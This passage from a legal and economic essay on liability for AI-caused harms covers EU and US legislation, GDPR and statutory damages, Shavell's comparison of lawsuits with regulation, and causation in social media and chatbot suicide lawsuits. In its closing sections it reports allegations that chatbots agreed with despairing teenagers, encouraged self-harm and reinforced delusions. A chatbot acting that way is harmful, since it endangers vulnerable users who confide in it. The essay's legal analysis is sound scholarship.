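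She recommended deleting the exclusion, letting courts demand evidence about systems outside the high-risk category, and offering the same help with evidence in discrimination cases. She also doubted that damages are always the best remedy. Some rights violations cause no harm that a court can value, and the victim may gain more from an order to stop the violation.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal already looked to be in trouble. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, argued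 that the proposal would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. This was a strange complaint about a law meant to bring national rules closer together, although the directive left so much to national law that its results would have differed between countries. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

A year later, on 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated the withdrawn directive again, Stanciuc reported. The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI, and compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

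Little of this addressed harms to rights. The maker of a charger that explodes is already liable. The AI Act provides for fines but does not compensate anyone. Kokalari had herself led Parliament's work on a package that delayed a core part of the Act.

### The AI LEAD Act

An American bill would go much further on manipulation than either European proposal. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate as S. 2937, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Its definition of harm covers property damage, physical injury, illness and death, but also "financial or reputational injury", mental anguish, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person".

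The bill avoids the flaw Wendehorst found in the European Parliament's draft, because a claimant would have to prove more than causation. The claimant would have to show that the developer was careless in its design or warnings, that it broke an express promise about the product, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. To establish a design defect, the claimant would normally have to show that there was a reasonable alternative design.

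Because the definition of harm includes lost money and distorted behaviour, a court can also use it to determine what an AI system should be safe from. The older applicants could propose the same tool without the deduction as an obvious alternative design. A customer of the manipulative shopping assistant could propose the same assistant without the fake countdown clocks.

How much manipulation the bill would cover depends on the words "highly offensive". American privacy law uses the same phrase to exclude minor intrusions, and a court might well decide that nudging a customer towards a slightly worse product is not highly offensive. The bill would then cover the most serious manipulation but miss the slight, widespread kind. It is unclear from the grammar whether the phrase also limits claims for emotional distress. Employees frightened into silence by monitoring software could perhaps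 argue that it had distorted their behaviour, but they would still have to show that the software was defective or its developer careless.

The bill does not mention discrimination by name, although lost wages would presumably count as a financial injury. It also leaves most of the liability with developers. An employer that used the hiring tool as its developer intended would be liable only if the developer was insolvent or otherwise out of reach.

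In a statement from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley promoted the bill by asking why AI should be different from a defective toy car that injures a child. The toy car, like the exploding charger, is an example of physical harm and does not explain why a developer should pay for distorted behaviour. Two more senators joined as cosponsors in March 2026. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks bills, had recorded no vote on the bill by August.

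### What European courts award for misused data

Since 2018, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given Europeans a right to compensation if they suffer "material or non-material damage" because an organisation has broken the regulation's rules. Wendehorst would like to extend this kind of liability, called non-compliance liability, so the GDPR's record is some guide to what an extension would achieve.

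In the leading case, Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour, so that it could sell address lists to advertisers. The estimate for one man was that he had a strong affinity with a particular party, and he was offended to be associated with it. The company had not passed the estimate on to anyone, but he said that it had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, and he asked for €1,000.

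In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must also prove damage and show that the breach caused it. But the court ruled that member states cannot deny compensation because the damage is too slight, and it left national courts to decide how much to award.

Later rulings made it easier to establish damage. In December 2023, after hackers had published Bulgarian tax agency data about millions of people, the court held that a well-founded fear of misuse could be enough. The following month, it ruled that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough, in a case where a German electronics shop had given a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within half an hour. In September 2025, it accepted that annoyance could count if the claimant proved it, in a case brought by a job applicant after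 a bank sent a message about his salary expectations to someone else who knew him.

The court said in 2024 that harm from a data breach is not by its nature less significant than physical injury. Supporters of liability for harms to rights can cite this, but it has not led to awards as large as those for physical injury. The court has also held that Article 82 exists to compensate, not to punish, so national courts may not raise an award because the company acted deliberately, and an apology can sometimes be sufficient compensation.

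The sums are usually small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided one of thousands of claims brought against Facebook's owner, Meta, after unknown people used a feature for finding friends by phone number to collect data about some 533 million users. The claimant wanted at least €1,000. A court in Bonn had awarded him €250, and an appeal court in Cologne had awarded nothing. The federal court held that even a brief loss of control over personal data is damage in itself, even if nobody misuses the data and the person feels no anxiety. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate.

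In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to an employee because his company had sent too much of his data to its parent company to test personnel software. Some awards are larger, such as the €5,000 that a court in Leipzig gave a Facebook user in July 2025 because Meta had tracked the user's activity on other websites. Botero Arcila describes an older Spanish case in which a man asked Google for more than €2.3 million over damaging search results and received €8,000.

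Small awards could still deter a company if enough people claimed them. About six million of the Facebook users were in Germany. At €100 each, Meta would owe them €600 million, more than twice the €265 million that Ireland's data protection authority fined it over the same scraping. But few people will go to court for €100, and only thousands of the six million did. Germany's federation of consumer organisations has started a collective action against Meta, which could bring the total closer to €600 million.

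The older applicants might already have a claim under the GDPR, because it restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied that restriction to a German credit-scoring company because lenders drew heavily on its scores. A hiring tool with an automatic pass mark looks similar. If the applicants didn't get the safeguards the GDPR requires, such as a chance to have a human reconsider the decision, each could seek compensation for any harm she could prove. She would still need evidence of the deduction to recover anything for the lost interview.

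### Fixed sums in the United States

Some American statutes set a sum for each violation, known as statutory damages, so that claimants do not have to put a value on their harm. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for instance, allows between $100 and $1,000 for each person if a company wilfully breaks the Act's rules.

A claim under that law led to *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold an alert that told businesses when a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The alert compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. A car dealer saw the alert for one of them, Sergio Ramirez, and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same alert in their files. A jury awarded each of them about $984 in statutory damages and more than $6,000 in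 punitive damages, and an appeals court reduced the total from over $60 million to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court then rejected most of the claims by five votes to four. To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury of their own, and the majority held that Congress cannot create such an injury just by attaching damages to a violation. TransUnion had sent businesses reports about 1,853 class members, who therefore had standing for the main claim, that the company had not taken reasonable steps to keep its files accurate. The other 6,332 did not, because there was no proof that anyone outside the company had seen their alerts. The majority compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that never leaves the writer's desk drawer. The case later settled for about $9 million.

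The older applicants would be in a stronger position than those 6,332 people, because the tool did send its scores to an employer and the court has long accepted unequal treatment as a concrete injury. Someone whose political opinions a chatbot had shifted slightly would have more difficulty showing such an injury. Even if Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, federal courts might not hear some claims for distorted behaviour. State courts can apply their own rules on standing, which are often looser.

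TransUnion's history also suggests that individual awards may do little to change a company's behavior. Before Ramirez sued, another car buyer, Sandra Cortez, won a case against the company over a false match with the same government list and ended up with $150,000 after the courts had ruled. That is a large sum for one mistaken alert, but TransUnion made few changes afterwards. Having to pay thousands of people at once was a larger financial risk.

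Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is an example of such a threat. It forbids companies from collecting fingerprints or face scans without written consent. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they do not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. The case concerned an amusement park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for his season pass.

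Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a claim under this law over a feature that recognised faces in photographs. Nearly 1.6 million people, under a quarter of those eligible, filed claims and received about $400 each. In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut the feature down worldwide and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the settlement may have played only a small part in the decision. Still, a company can ignore occasional €100 awards much more easily than a $650 million settlement.

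Fixed sums can also produce absurd results. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required employees to scan their fingerprints to use its computers. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. By the company's estimate, damages could have exceeded $17 billion for about 9,500 employees. White Castle settled for roughly $9.4 million, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award. Some companies prefer to keep products out of Illinois, as Sony does with Aibo, a robot dog that recognises its owners' faces.

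Violations of the Illinois law are easy to prove because a company either obtained written consent before the scan or did not. A legislature could write a similar rule for hiring tools, with a fixed payment to every applicant scored by a tool that its vendor had not yet tested for age bias. At €100 per applicant, skipping the test for ten thousand applicants would cost €1 million, five times the price of retraining the tool. An equivalent rule is much harder to devise for a shopping assistant that pressures its customers slightly too much.

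## The case for leaving diffuse harms to public authorities

Some lawyers and economists think damages are the wrong instrument for diffuse harms, however generous the law makes them. A right to €100 is worth nothing to people who never learn that a company has harmed them, and little to people who would have to spend several evenings claiming it. On this view, the law should let a pedestrian sue over a broken leg but leave the policing of mass manipulation to a public authority, which can act without waiting for a victim to come forward.

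### Lawsuits and regulation compared

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) is still a common starting point for comparing the two. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared how well each controls the risk of accidents using four factors: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability is suited to the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

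The maker of the delivery robot knows more than any official about how well its sensors work in the rain and how crowded its routes are. If an authority sets one speed limit for every pavement robot, some will go needlessly slowly on empty streets and others will go too fast past schools. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), formalizes this point. If an authority cannot tell which companies pose more risk, its best option is to require the precautions that suit a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous ones spend too little. A company that expects to pay damages can instead fit its precautions to its own risks.

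The maker of a shopping assistant also knows more than the authority, because it can run experiments to learn which customers panic at a countdown clock. But what victims know matters too. Unlike the pedestrian, who knows what hit her, a customer who buys a kettle does not know that the assistant exploited her tendency to panic. Shavell points out in a later encyclopedia entry, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), that lawsuits draw on what victims know about how they were harmed, and that regulation may do better when finding out requires an official investigation.

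A company that could not pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, since it cannot lose more than it owns. Insurance would normally cover a pedestrian's injured leg. The largest AI companies could pay a billion-euro bill for mass manipulation, but a start-up could not. Whether a company can pay therefore depends at least as much on its size as on the kind of harm. An authority can order a start-up to remove fake countdown clocks regardless of how much money it has.

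Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. For robot accidents, lawsuits may still be cheaper than regulation, because their costs arise only after an accident, whereas inspectors must also check robots that would never have hurt anyone. For manipulation, regulation is cheaper, because the manipulation goes on every day and courts would have to value each customer's loss, while an authority could examine the one version of the software that all customers use.

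The two cases differ most in whether anybody will sue. The pedestrian has a large loss, knows when it happened, and can read the company's name on the side of the robot. Shavell's model shows what happens without such a claimant. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident when a company spends x on precautions, h the harm an accident causes, y the company's assets, and q the chance that a victim sues. Society is best off if the company chooses x to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Under liability, the company minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it pays only if somebody sues, and never more than it owns. If q is close to zero, the company will spend almost nothing on precautions, however large h is.

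### A million losses of €20

Suppose fake countdown clocks lead a million customers to each pay €20 more than they otherwise would, and one of them finds out. The court charges €50, and she needs eight hours to gather her evidence, fill in the forms and attend a hearing. If she values her time at €15 an hour, recovering €20 will cost her €170 in fees and time. Even if she is certain to win and the company has to reimburse the court fee, she ends up €100 worse off.

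Economists call her decision to do nothing rational apathy. Faure and Weber (2015), in *Dispersed losses in tort law. An economic analysis*, give free-riding and a lack of information as further reasons why victims of small, widespread harms do not sue. If another customer sues and the company drops the clocks, she benefits without doing anything, so she and every other customer may as well wait. Most of them will not know that there is anything to sue over.

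Her choice is sensible for her but bad for customers as a whole. Shavell gives the example of a harm that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends a hundredth of the resulting loss on preventing it. Here that would mean spending €200,000 to prevent losses of €20 million. Because each customer's loss is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues and the company keeps the clocks. If customers had a reason to sue, the company would remove the clocks and no lawsuit would take place.

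One remedy is to raise the damages. If only one customer in ten thousand claims, the company pays a hundred people €20 each, or €2,000 in all. Shavell's rule for injurers who often escape liability is to divide the damages by the probability that they have to pay, which would give each claimant €200,000. That makes sense for a polluter whom victims can rarely identify. But €200,000 for an overpriced kettle would attract far more than a hundred claimants, and if all million customers claimed, the company would owe €200 billion.

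Shavell's work is a better argument for adding a public authority than for taking away people's right to sue. In his model, the best arrangement is often a regulatory minimum together with the prospect of damages, which pushes riskier companies to do more than the minimum. This suits the robot case. When lawsuits are rare enough, however, regulation alone works as well as the two together. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), Shavell recommends using liability in full and taxing harmful activity only to make up for the lawsuits that nobody brings.

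### What collective actions change

A collective action lets one lawsuit cover many people's losses. *The Class Action Rule* describes a small harm to each member of a large group as the most compelling use for it. The million customers together have €20 million at stake, so a lawsuit that costs €3 million is worth bringing, and the company has a reason to remove the clocks before anyone sues. Germany's consumer federation is attempting something similar against Meta.

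If each customer had lost 20 cents, however, the total would be €200,000, and the lawsuit would cost far more than it could recover. Faure and Weber think companies have no reason to fear collective claims for compensation when the harm to each person is that small. They look instead at fines, punitive damages and procedures that skim off the wrongdoer's profit.

Even a well-funded collective action needs somebody to discover the fake clocks and a way to work out whom they affected. That is hard because a fake clock hurries only some customers, whereas an inflated price hurts every buyer equally. In many European countries, a collective action also covers only people who sign up, and those who would not bother to sue may not bother to sign up either. Employees who have stopped talking about a union out of fear would have to reveal that they have something to say about one.

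The older applicants have more at stake, and an authority could give them the evidence they lack by testing the hiring tool and publishing the results.

An American law review article, *Torts for Nonvictims*, goes further and proposes letting people who have suffered no harm sue, selecting those whom compensation would most easily motivate. A retired engineer with free time, for example, might then sue over the countdown clocks. In the United States, the federal rule on standing would probably limit him to state courts.

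### When there are no losses to add up

Collective actions add up individual losses, but some harms from AI do not consist of individual losses. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. A man whom the system treats unfairly because of his skin colour suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in the same position. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everybody shares, including people the system never scans. In this example, that interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

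In these terms, the million losses of €20 are a collective harm. If similar techniques swing an election, the harm is societal, because people who never saw a targeted message have to live with the result. Smuha also gives the example of officials who rely on software they cannot assess. This weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with those officials.

She thinks individual rights fail here partly because, as the economists say, people don't know about the harm or find it too small to fight over. She adds what she calls the egocentrism problem, where people agree to a practice because they gain from it, even though it harms others. A woman may hand over her data in return for a free app, and a political campaign may use what it learns from her to target her neighbour, who didn't agree to any of this. The woman has the right to object to the use of her data but doesn't want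 to.

### The example of environmental law

Smuha proposes environmental law as a model. A single discharge into a river may do little harm, the damage may appear years later, and the people who live near the factory may not care about the people downstream. European lawmakers therefore set common standards rather than leaving environmental protection to whoever happened to sue. They also required the planners of major projects to assess the environmental effects and hear the public's comments before going ahead. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information about the results.

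Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, anyone can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason. Members of the public can challenge official decisions in court without proving they were personally harmed. Countries may set conditions on who can sue, but recognised environmental groups generally meet those conditions.

If the same approach applied to AI, a benefits office that wanted to use software to help decide claims would first have to publish an assessment of the software's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and invite comments. Independent auditors could check the software once it was running. If the office skipped a step, any member of the public could take it to court. Smuha suggests exploring whether to extend these rights to private systems that have become part of the public sphere, such as social media platforms. The draft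 AI Act she reviewed did not even let people complain to the supervisory authorities, although the final Act does.

Smuha admits that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than oil on a beach. She suggests breaking such concepts into parts that an agency can track, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. An authority can also regulate a practice without measuring its effects. Just as a food inspector can close a dirty kitchen before anyone falls ill, an authority can ban fake countdown clocks without proving that they misled any particular customer.

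Public enforcement works only for practices that a rule can describe. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that EU rules miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are each lawful. Similarly, an inspector who checks lenders' tools one at a time may find nothing to forbid, even if their combined effect is discriminatory.

### Can regulators do the job?

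Companies employ many of the experts on AI and hold most of the data, so critics say that officials know too little to regulate it well. An authority with the right powers can learn more by demanding records and comparing companies that never see each other's results. In an extended version of Shavell's model, regulators may know something about the general level of risk that companies do not. The case for regulation in the model is also stronger when companies pose similar risks, which may be true of companies whose shopping assistants are built on the same few AI models. Even if a company knows more than regulators about manipulation, it has little financial reason to use that knowledge to protect people if it never has to pay for the harm.

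Regulators may also start to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. This objection is awkward because it follows from the same small individual losses that deter customers from suing. The countdown clocks are worth up to €20 million to the company but cost each customer €20, so the company hires lobbyists and the customers do not. Rights like those in the Aarhus Convention would help by letting campaign groups challenge an authority's decisions in court, but the groups would need funding. Private enforcement has a similar weakness, since the lawyers who run a collective action may accept a low settlement that covers their own fees.

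An authority's priorities can change with the government. In April 2025 President Trump told US federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group. The job applicants suing Workday could continue because officials can't drop a private claim. This risk is greater with political manipulation, because the authority policing how chatbots influence voters might answer to politicians who want those votes. Fixed terms and a protected budget can make an authority more independent, but a determined legislature can remove both. It can also cut back private rights, as Illinois did with biometric privacy.

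Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew. American courts let claimants demand internal emails and test results before trial, and some of these become public, whereas a regulator may have to keep what it learns confidential. European claimants usually get much less. But public bodies can sue too, and the tobacco industry's internal papers became public largely through lawsuits that American states brought in the 1990s.

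Fines, unlike damages, usually go to the state, which hardly matters to someone who has lost €20. Shavell argues that insurance compensates people much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the main justification for liability must be that it prevents harm. But nobody sells insurance against an unfair rejection by a hiring tool, and the 300 applicants who lost interviews would get nothing from a fine on its maker.

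### Where the three views disagree

Much of the disagreement about diffuse harms is about facts. One question is whether anyone can prove what caused them. Damages can work if re-running a hiring tool's scores identifies the 300 affected applicants, but they are a poor remedy if nobody can tell which customers bought something because of a fake countdown clock. People also disagree about whether the harm falls on anyone in particular. Supporters of damages can point to the man the Austrian postal service linked to a political party, while supporters of public enforcement worry more about elections and public debate, where there may be nobody to compensate.

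Keeping discrimination out of the product liability directive is much easier to defend if authorities actually enforce the AI Act. If they do not, giving people a right to €100 may still be better than relying on the Act, even if few people use that right.

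## How claimants prove that an AI system or platform made someone ill

An X-ray can show that the delivery robot's victim has a broken leg, but no scan can show that an app caused someone's depression, and many people become depressed without using the app. Courts faced the same difficulty with drugs and chemicals long before chatbots existed, and they often start from a simple fraction.

### From a group's risk to one person's illness

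Suppose an illness affects 1 in 10,000 people who never use a product and 3 in 10,000 people who do. A million users will then have 300 cases between them, about 100 of which would have happened anyway. The product caused the other 200, but doctors may be unable to tell which patients those are. If a court knows only that a claimant used the product and fell ill, the chance that the product was responsible is 200 in 300, or 67%. This is the probability of causation:

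(r1 − r0) / r1

Here r1 is the rate of the illness with exposure to the product and r0 is the rate without it. In the example, (3 − 1)/3 is 67%, which is enough to make causation more likely than not. The fraction exceeds one half only if exposure more than doubles the rate. In a 1997 case about Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects, the Texas Supreme Court required claimants who rely on population studies to show that large an increase. Other American courts treat a doubled rate as useful evidence but do not require it.

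A strict threshold works badly for common illnesses. Suppose 20% of teenagers who don't use an app become depressed, compared with 25% of those who do. The app would cause 50,000 cases of depression among a million users, but the probability that it caused any particular user's depression would be only 20%, so none of them could win on these figures alone. By contrast, the product in the first example made 200 people ill, and its maker might have to compensate all 300 who fell ill. The same calculation gives the rejected job applicant's one in twenty chance, using rejection rates of 63% and 60%.

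The formula assumes that the two groups would have been equally healthy without the product. But teenagers may spend more time on their phones because they are already unhappy, and a study that ignored this would overestimate how many cases phones caused. Epidemiologists call this kind of distortion confounding. They try to remove it by comparing people with similar histories or, where possible, by running randomised trials, but nobody could ethically run a trial to test whether a chatbot drives people to suicide.

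Another assumption is that exposure protects nobody. A chatbot might comfort some lonely users and make others worse. If it prevented 40 of the 100 cases that would have happened without it and caused 240 new ones, researchers would still count 300 cases and attribute 67% of them to the chatbot. The true share would be 240 in 300, or 80%.

The fraction can also understate causation when exposure only hastens an illness. Suppose a study counts diagnoses by the age of 25 and finds 300 per million in both groups, but the exposed people fell ill at 15 on average and the others at 20. The formula gives zero, although the exposure may have made each of the 300 ill five years earlier. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have raised this objection since the late 1980s. A rate well short of double is therefore poor evidence that a product did not harm a particular claimant.

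Courts usually know more about a claimant than her exposure and illness. If her parents and siblings all had depression before the app existed, her own risk was above average even without it, so the app is probably less likely to have caused her illness. If a doctor can rule out the other common causes, the app is more likely to have caused it. Claimants therefore combine evidence about groups with evidence about themselves, as in a recent Los Angeles case.

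### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Both platforms use AI to choose what people see, but much of her case concerned simpler features, such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. Hers was the first of more than twenty planned test trials, which help lawyers judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial began, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

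Judge Carolyn Kuhl described some of the evidence in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), which sent the case to trial. On general causation, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot concluded that certain design features could cause the kinds of mental harm K.G.M. described. On specific causation, K.G.M. testified that infinite scroll had harmed her, autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Her mother said that she learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter had started using the apps, and that she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone" had she known earlier.

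K.G.M. reached the jury with an expert's opinion that the features could cause such harm and her own account of what they had done to her. Together, these were enough to create a dispute for jurors to resolve, and she did not need a probability of causation above 50%.

She had another causal problem that a claimant in a drug case would not have. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M. therefore had to show that the design had harmed her separately from the posts and videos. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led her to content. Kuhl replied that a feature can be harmful in itself if it drives someone to keep watching, even if the content also does harm. She left the jury to decide whether infinite scroll itself had harmed K.G.M. or had only led her to content.

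Meta blamed K.G.M.'s problems on her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, PBS reported. YouTube focused on how she had used its service and argued that the service was not social media. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Ten of the twelve sided with K.G.M. on every question, Good Morning America reported, and California requires only nine to agree in a civil case.

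The jurors' verdict forms are clear, though commentators have disagreed about what the jury decided. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors answered yes to seven questions. They found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that this was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M. harm. They also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, that users would not realise this, and that a reasonable company would have warned them. The jurors found that Meta had not warned users adequately, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm. They gave the same seven answers in the *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

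The jury decided negligence, and neither form has a question about strict liability or about whether a product was defective. Kuhl had removed strict liability from these cases in October 2023, when she ruled that social media platforms were not "products" for that purpose. A month later, a federal judge in charge of parallel lawsuits instead went through the platforms' features one at a time and let some of the product liability claims continue.

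K.G.M. had to prove that social media was a "substantial factor" in her struggles, which means that it was a cause of them. California's standard jury instructions say that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, and that conduct normally does not count if the same harm would have occurred without it. News reports also made this test sound easier than it was, with PBS saying that she did not have to prove that social media had caused her struggles. She did not have to prove that the platforms were the only cause, as Thomson Reuters (2026) pointed out in an analysis for lawyers, so jurors could believe everything Meta said about her home life and still find Meta liable.

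The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and made Meta responsible for 70% of it and YouTube for 30%. It also found, in the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. She had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". The finding allowed the jury to add $3 million in punitive damages.

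The companies asked for a new trial, and Kuhl refused on 9 June. Sunil (2026) reported in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* that she wrote there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Both companies appealed in July. Besides relying on Section 230, they may argue that the causal evidence was too weak, according to *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an article on the corporate law blog The Race to the Bottom. In June, more than 3,300 similar lawsuits were pending in California's courts and about 2,400 in federal court.

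The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, 2026). Companies settle for many reasons, so the settlements are weak evidence of whether the teenagers could have proved their claims.

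K.G.M.'s verdict shows that a claimant can persuade a jury even when their mental illness has several possible causes. It shows less about what made the platforms harmful, because the jurors considered "design or operation" as a whole and did not have to name a feature. A company that wanted to comply would not know whether to remove infinite scroll, autoplay or both. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues in *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* that calling a platform addictive should not be enough. R Street would require claimants to identify a particular feature and prove that its danger was foreseeable, that the company could reasonably have guarded against it, and that the failure to do so injured them. This would give companies clearer guidance, but it would also make cases harder for claimants to prove, because features that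 hold a user's attention work together and only the company can easily test them separately.

### Chatbots as products

Claims against chatbot companies have got further with strict liability. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of her case.

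Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia complained of defects in its design, such as the lack of an effective age check, but not to the extent that she complained of the ideas or expressions in it. A court used similar reasoning to reject strict liability for the mushroom encyclopedia's publisher. Conway said only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, though Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, summarised the ruling as holding that a chatbot's output is not protected speech.

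The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Instagram. On Instagram, users write the posts and Meta designs the feed, but a chatbot's developer is responsible for both the app and the model that writes the replies. If a model tends to agree with whatever a despairing user tells it, that tendency comes from its training, which looks like design, but the user encounters it only as words. Conway did not have to decide whether it counts as design or content. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app had caused Sewell's death and no appeal court reviewed her ruling.

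In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a Californian couple are suing over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide in April 2025. The legal news service MLex's case file, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. The parents also propose something close to a reasonable alternative design. They say that OpenAI already had technology to cut off users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

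OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 reply to the lawsuit, it said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the system had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

In early 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request are wrongful death claims over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reported. Other claimants say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions.

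*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI faced over twenty lawsuits by June, including one from Florida. Eight more states sued on a single day in October, and private claimants filed another five cases around the same time, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided any of the chatbot cases, so the evidence in them is still mostly the claimants' own account.

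### What logs and medical records can prove

A chatbot user leaves a dated transcript of the whole exposure, showing how often she used the system, what she told it and what it replied. Her family can often read it without the company's help. By contrast, someone who took a drug twenty years ago may not remember the dose, and a worker may never have known which chemicals were in the air.

A transcript can help prove several parts of a claim. Replies that encourage self-harm are evidence of a defect. If the user said she was in danger, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The transcript's dates also show whether the illness began before or after the conversations and how soon the injury followed. In a case described in CBS News' *She confided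 in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), a mother can point to what her daughter and the chatbot wrote in the daughter's last hours.

The same transcript can help the defendant. OpenAI relies on Adam's messages about his earlier suicidal thoughts and on the replies that told him to seek help. Even a complete log cannot show what the user would have done if he had never opened the chatbot, or if it had ended the conversation.

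Medical records help fill that gap, because they show the claimant's health before the exposure and which other causes doctors considered. Defendants search them for other explanations, as Meta did in K.G.M.'s case. Before the second Los Angeles trial, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence could suggest another cause, but it could also make jurors think that the company had harmed someone who was already vulnerable. A defendant is usually still liable even if a healthier person would have suffered less.

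A claimant with no history of illness has fewer rival explanations to rebut. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about philosophy over three months. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. In the formula's terms, they are arguing that r0 was very low for a boy like him. This evidence is useful but doesn't prove that the chatbot caused his death. American health officials have found that about half of the people who die by suicide had no known mental health condition, and most of those deaths had nothing to do with a chatbot.

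### When the harm passes through a person's own decision

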